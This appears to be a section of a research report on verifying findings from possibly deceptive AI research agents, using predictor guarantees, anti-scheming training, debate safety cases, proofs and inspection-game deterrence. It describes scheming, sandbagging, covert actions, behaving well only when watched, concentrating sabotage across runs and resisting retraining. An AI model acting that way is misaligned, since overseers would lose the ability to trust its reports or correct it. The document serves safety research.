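*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, in any group that scores about equally well on the training objective. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. For example, if *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

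The theorem is reassuring only if the real values of *R* and *C* are small, which the group argues for but doesn't prove. It expects *R* to be tiny because the harms it considers require many coordinated errors, and *C* to be modest because training doesn't reward causing harm. The assumption that harm requires many errors fits poorly when the harm is a wrong research finding, because a company might drop a good safety method over one wrong answer. The argument also doesn't cover honest, uncoordinated mistakes.

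A predictor also does less than a research agent, because someone still has to plan and run the experiments. Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 that people could use the predictor's probabilities to design experiments, but warned that anyone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to reach a goal and telling it what happened. The 2026 guarantee doesn't cover agents built on the predictor. The group also doesn't supply a finished algorithm for relabelling the text.

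So this approach might be more useful to an overseer as a second opinion than as a replacement for the research agent. The 2025 proposal includes a guardrail, in which the predictor estimates the harm an agent's next action could cause and blocks the action if the risk is too high. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining such a predictor with independent verification and operational controls. An overseer could also use the predictor to estimate how likely an agent's report is to be true. If this worked, the overseer would have a source of information with no interest in the outcome.

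### Training a model not to act covertly

OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to make existing agents more honest. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how they trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of rules and reason about them before acting. The rules forbid covert actions and strategic deception, and require the model to report violations. If the model can't comply, it must refuse the task and raise the problem. The researchers hoped that the models would behave well because of these rules, rather than just become more careful to avoid getting caught.

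They counted an action as covert if the model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task, which would include hiding results. They then tested the models in more than 180 situations that differed from those in training. Covert actions fell about thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

The improvement was much smaller in conversations that resembled ordinary use of ChatGPT, where deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured this differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, and it doesn't fully understand why the improvements differed. One possible reason is that the trained models were more likely to recognise that they were being tested. A model acted covertly more often when the researchers removed statements about being tested from its reasoning, and less often when they inserted them.

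A rough calculation shows how much of the fall this could explain. Suppose that o3 originally suspected a test 20% of the time and never acted covertly when it did. To reach 13% overall, it must have acted covertly in 16.25% of the other cases (0.8 × 16.25% = 13%). If training changed only how often o3 suspected a test, it would have to suspect one 97.5% of the time for the rate to fall to 0.4%. That seems very high, so the training probably did reduce deception. But the size of the reduction is unknown, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

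A drop in observed deception is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a system deceives less. OpenAI compares the problem to punishing a cheat, who may only learn to cheat more carefully. The survey *AI Deception* describes an arms race in which attempts to reduce deception favour models that deceive more covertly.

OpenAI's March 2026 follow-up, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, found the same ambiguity in the ordinary version of o3. "Metagaming" here means reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor a task, beyond anything in the task's own story. In a test that strongly pushed the model towards falsifying a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples between a late stage of capability training and release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers can't yet tell whether the model learned to be honest for good reasons or stopped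 writing down its thoughts about the grader. In a sandbagging test, metagaming and misbehaviour both increased, with misbehaviour rising from 1.7% to 10.8%.

Researchers may eventually find ways to measure a model's motives without relying on what it writes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that when a model reasons at length about grading, it is hard to attribute its final action to any one consideration. One of the paper's methods avoids this problem by training the model on synthetic documents.

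Training can also widen the gap between watched and unwatched behaviour. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) trained an open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, to have traits that ordinary training might plausibly produce: a goal of helping as many people as possible over time, a view of rules as a means to an end, and knowledge of how oversight works. The researchers then gave the model jobs in which a company rule conflicted with helping the customer. As a sales assistant, for example, it had to recommend a paid plan to customers who only needed the free one.

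The researchers rewarded the model for doing the task well and following the rule, but only in sessions where it could find out that someone was monitoring it. A model that followed the rule only when watched would therefore earn the same reward as one that always followed it. Before this training, the model followed the rule more often when watched than when unwatched, by 1 to 18 percentage points depending on the job. Afterwards, the difference was 43 to 95 points, because the model had learned to follow the rule under observation but hadn't changed what it did the rest of the time.

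This result shows that developers can reward only good behaviour, with no error in the reward, and still end up with a model that is less trustworthy when nobody is watching. They might avoid this by also training the model on tasks it believes are unobserved, if they can make that convincing. The result doesn't show that ordinary training turns models into schemers, since a control model without the implanted traits mostly showed no such effect. It also reproduced fully on one other model, partly on a second, and not at all on a third family of models.

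### Findings that don't depend on who produced them

An overseer who can't tell whether an agent is honest can still accept some of its findings. For example, a program called a proof checker can verify that each step of a formal mathematical proof follows from earlier ones. If the checker accepts the proof, the theorem follows from its starting assumptions, whether or not the agent that wrote the proof was honest.

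The overseer still has to make sure that the theorem is the right one. For instance, a company might want a proof that its software never sends customers' data outside its network. If the agent's definition of "customers' data" leaves out phone numbers, the proof could be valid even though the software leaks them. But a person can read a one-page statement of the theorem far more easily than a 500-page proof, or can write the statement before the agent starts work. The proof checker also has to be somewhere the agent can't alter it.

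Empirical safety results are much harder to verify without trusting the people or machines that produced them. For example, the agent reported that a new training method reduced deceptive answers from 80 to 20 in 1,000. The overseer could rule out invented data by rerunning the agent's code and getting the same numbers, but that wouldn't reveal the second set of questions, on which the method made no difference. To find that problem, someone else would have to repeat the study with their own questions, and then judge which questions were closer to real use.

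| Finding | What the overseer can check without trusting the agent | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A computer-checked proof | Every step | Whether the theorem answers the real question |
| An example, such as a message that gets past a monitor | Whether it works, by trying it | How much such examples matter |
| A measured effect, such as 80 falling to 20 | Whether it appears again in a fresh study | Whether the test resembles real use |
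| A failure to find something | Very little | How hard the agent looked |

Proofs don't stop an agent from misleading its overseer in other ways. It could choose to prove only theorems that favour its preferred method, or it could sandbag and then say that it couldn't find a proof.

### Making AI systems argue

Debate is meant to help people judge answers they can't check directly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al., 2025) applies it to an AI research agent that might sabotage research inside an AI company. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting.

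In the hypothetical setting, the agent works in an offline data centre. Developers send it a question, and it might work for 12 hours before sending back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. A separate copy of the model, which can't run code, helps them think of research ideas.

The model learns to be honest by playing a game. One player, the prover, breaks a conclusion down into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. They follow a single line of argument in increasing detail until they reach a question simple enough for a judge to answer. In practice, the judge is a model that imitates human judges. If the prover claimed that the new training method worked, the estimator might assign a low probability to the claim that the 1,000 questions resembled real use, and the debate could then focus on that claim. The game's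 designers want honesty to be the best strategy for both players.

The safety case makes four main claims:

- Training has taught the model to play the game well.
- A model that plays well gives correct answers, apart from a small share of mistakes.
- This share stays small during real work, because debate and training continue throughout.
- The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with so few mistakes.

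The claim about learning to play well assumes that the model doesn't deliberately underperform in training. A strategic model might avoid trying out a winning argument so that training never reinforces it. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out and call it a major gap. The argument therefore still assumes a non-strategic system, but in a narrower sense. They think this narrower assumption is easier to work with, because researchers would only have to show that the model isn't passing up rewards, without defining or detecting scheming.

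The two main difficulties with the claim about correct answers are that judges may have biases a clever debater can exploit, and that a dishonest debater might make an argument with a flaw so well hidden that neither side can find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) presents a version of the game intended to solve the second problem. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), this version lets an honest debater win with about as much computing power as a dishonest one, provided that small changes in the probabilities don't change the overall answer. The same paper points out that even honest debaters might reveal information they shouldn't.

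In experiments with people and language models, debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but as of 2025 experiments hadn't shown the same gain when the debaters knew little or nothing more than the judges. A research agent usually knows things about its experiments that the overseer doesn't, so debate might help here, though the opposing debater would need access to the same records.

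The claim about harm depends on how many bad steps it takes to sabotage a study. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 steps in each run, 0.1% of its steps are bad, and sabotage requires five bad steps in the same run. If the bad steps occur at random, only about 0.4% of runs will contain five or more. But if 0.1% is just an average over many runs, a strategic agent could concentrate its bad steps in some of them. Over 1,000 runs it could take 1,000 bad steps, five in each of 200 runs, and so sabotage 20% of the runs.

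Resetting the data centre makes it harder for an agent to spread a plan over several runs. Buhl and colleagues note that copies of the same model might still coordinate without communicating, because each could work out what the others would do. They also warn that their final check on a paper might miss claims that are true but subtly misleading, so an agent might still be able to steer the paper's conclusions.

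They say the argument isn't strong with current techniques and intend it for low-stakes settings, where a few mistakes can't do much damage. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises this kind of safety case more generally. Engineers in established industries use safety cases to deal with hazards throughout a system's life, whereas AI researchers have tended to use them to justify a system that already exists. Other researchers design deployments to stay safe even if the model schemes.

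### How much checking deters a cheat?

Arms inspectors can't assume that the other side is honest. In the early 1960s, the US arms control agency commissioned studies that used game theory to plan inspections (Avenhaus, 2004, *Applications of Inspection Games*). The theory assumes that the inspected party may manipulate its data to hide violations and that the inspector can't check everything (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002, *Inspection games*). Arms control has therefore long had a theory for dealing with the strategic states that own weapons, even though the rules on autonomous weapons treat the weapon itself as non-strategic.

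It applies easily to a research agent. Suppose the agent gains 1 from a false finding that nobody detects, loses 4 if the overseer catches it, and gets 0 for an honest finding. The overseer checks a share *r* of all findings, chosen at random, and a check exposes a false finding with probability *q*. The chance of catching a false finding is then *rq*, so the agent's average gain from cheating is

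(1 − *rq*) × 1 − *rq* × 4 = 1 − 5*rq*.

Cheating is worse than honesty if this is below zero, which means that *rq* must be above 1/5. With a gain of *d* and a loss of *b*, the same steps give

*r* > *d* / (*q*(*b* + *d*)).

| Chance that a check exposes a false finding | Share of findings the overseer must check |
|---|---|
| 100% | More than 20% |
| 50% | More than 40% |
| 25% | More than 80% |
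| Below 20% | No amount of checking is enough |

If checks expose only 10% of false findings, for example, an agent can expect to gain 0.5 from each false finding even when the overseer checks everything (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4). This may be a realistic problem, because human auditors couldn't reliably identify sabotaged studies even with full records. An overseer whose checks miss this much needs to improve them before adding more.

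The overseer should also check important findings more often. If a false finding about the company's next model were worth 16 to the agent, perfect checks would have to cover more than 80% of such findings (16/20). Avenhaus similarly reports that inspectors should put more effort into the areas where violators would gain most.

His example of ticket inspections in Munich shows how a sensible checking rate can still fail. In his model, inspectors should check a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine. If a ticket cost €3 and the fine was €60, they would check 5%. Munich's actual figures roughly fitted the formula, but the fines covered only about half the inspectors' cost. One likely reason is that regular fare dodgers often spotted the inspectors in time. An agent could avoid detection in the same way if it knew which findings the overseer would check, so the overseer should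 choose which ones to check only after the agent has handed them in.

Checks can also reject honest work. Suppose they expose half of all false findings but wrongly reject 10% of honest ones, and the agent loses 4 whenever a finding is rejected. The agent then loses 0.4*r* on average when it works honestly, which makes honest work less attractive, so the overseer has to check about 48% of findings instead of 40%.

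Another problem is that the overseer has a reason to stop checking an agent that always behaves honestly, because the checks use resources and produce only false alarms. But once the overseer stops, the agent again has an incentive to cheat. Avenhaus shows that the inspector can solve this by credibly announcing a policy in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) also finds that inspectors are better off when they can commit to a policy. A company that wanted to use this result would have to keep paying for checks even after years without finding anything wrong.

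### What could an AI lose?

A state that breaks an arms treaty may face sanctions. It is much less clear what "loses 4" could mean for an AI, because that depends on what the AI wants.

A reward-seeker could lose part of its score. Developers can make this penalty as large as they like in training, but they can't be sure what the model will learn from it. It might become more honest, or just better at choosing falsehoods that the checks miss.

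A schemer that is caught could lose its chance to pursue its aim later, so a model that expects its developers to replace it next month has much less to lose. Bengio and colleagues warn that such a model might act against people even if it wasn't sure of success. If the loss fell from 4 to 0.25, even perfect checks would have to cover more than 80% of findings (1/1.25) to deter it.

The overseer must also be able to impose the loss. As Bengio and colleagues argue, agreements tend to last when neither side can be sure of winning a conflict, and a sufficiently powerful AI might no longer need to keep its agreements. In the inspection game, a system that could prevent its own retraining would lose nothing by getting caught, so no checking rate would make honesty the better choice. Deterrence is therefore most promising for agents that people can still easily control.

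Penalties also do little to prevent behaviour that isn't a choice. A higher fine, for example, won't stop many passengers from forgetting their monthly ticket at home. Much of the misreporting by today's agents looks more like a habit of exaggeration than a calculated risk. Random checks are still useful because they can catch a false finding before anyone relies on it.

### Don't human scientists have interests too?

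Scientists want promotions, grants and fame, and some of them cheat. Other scientists have caught them without first having to establish that everyone in the field was honest, and perhaps the same approach can work for AI agents. In 2002, Bell Labs dismissed Jan Hendrik Schön, a celebrated young physicist, after an investigation found that he had fabricated or falsified data. Other laboratories had failed to reproduce his results, and colleagues had noticed the same random noise in graphs of different experiments.

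This is a good reason not to demand perfect honesty from an agent before using its work. But some protections that work on people may work less well on AI. Most scientists care about their reputations, which can last for decades. Developers may replace a model within months, and the model may not care what people think of it afterwards.

Sanctions raise the same difficulty as "loses 4". We know roughly why a scientist would hate to lose a job or retract a famous paper, but we don't know whether a model has any comparable fear. But a company can give a model the same task a thousand times, read its written reasoning and retrain it, which no university can do with a professor.

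The biggest difference from human scientists may be that copies of one model tend to behave alike. Suppose 1% of scientists would falsify a particular result, and a certain model has a 1% chance of doing so. Three unrelated scientists would all falsify it only one time in a million, but three copies that always behave the same way would all do so 1% of the time. Among 1,000 scientists, about ten would cheat and the other 990 could expose them, but 1,000 copies might either all cheat or all be honest.

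The similarity can also help the overseer, because one confirmed case of sabotage is evidence about every copy. *Recursive Inspection Games* mentions that a party caught breaking the rules may face much tighter surveillance. A developer could tighten surveillance on all copies of a model at once. A schemer that cared about the other copies would then have more to lose by getting caught.

Checks by models from different companies would be more independent, though probably less so than checks by unrelated people, since the models learn from much of the same text through similar methods. Human replication and outside reviews like METR's are slower and more expensive than checks by models. An overseer could save them for the most important findings and a random sample of the rest, and leave routine checks to an unrelated model.
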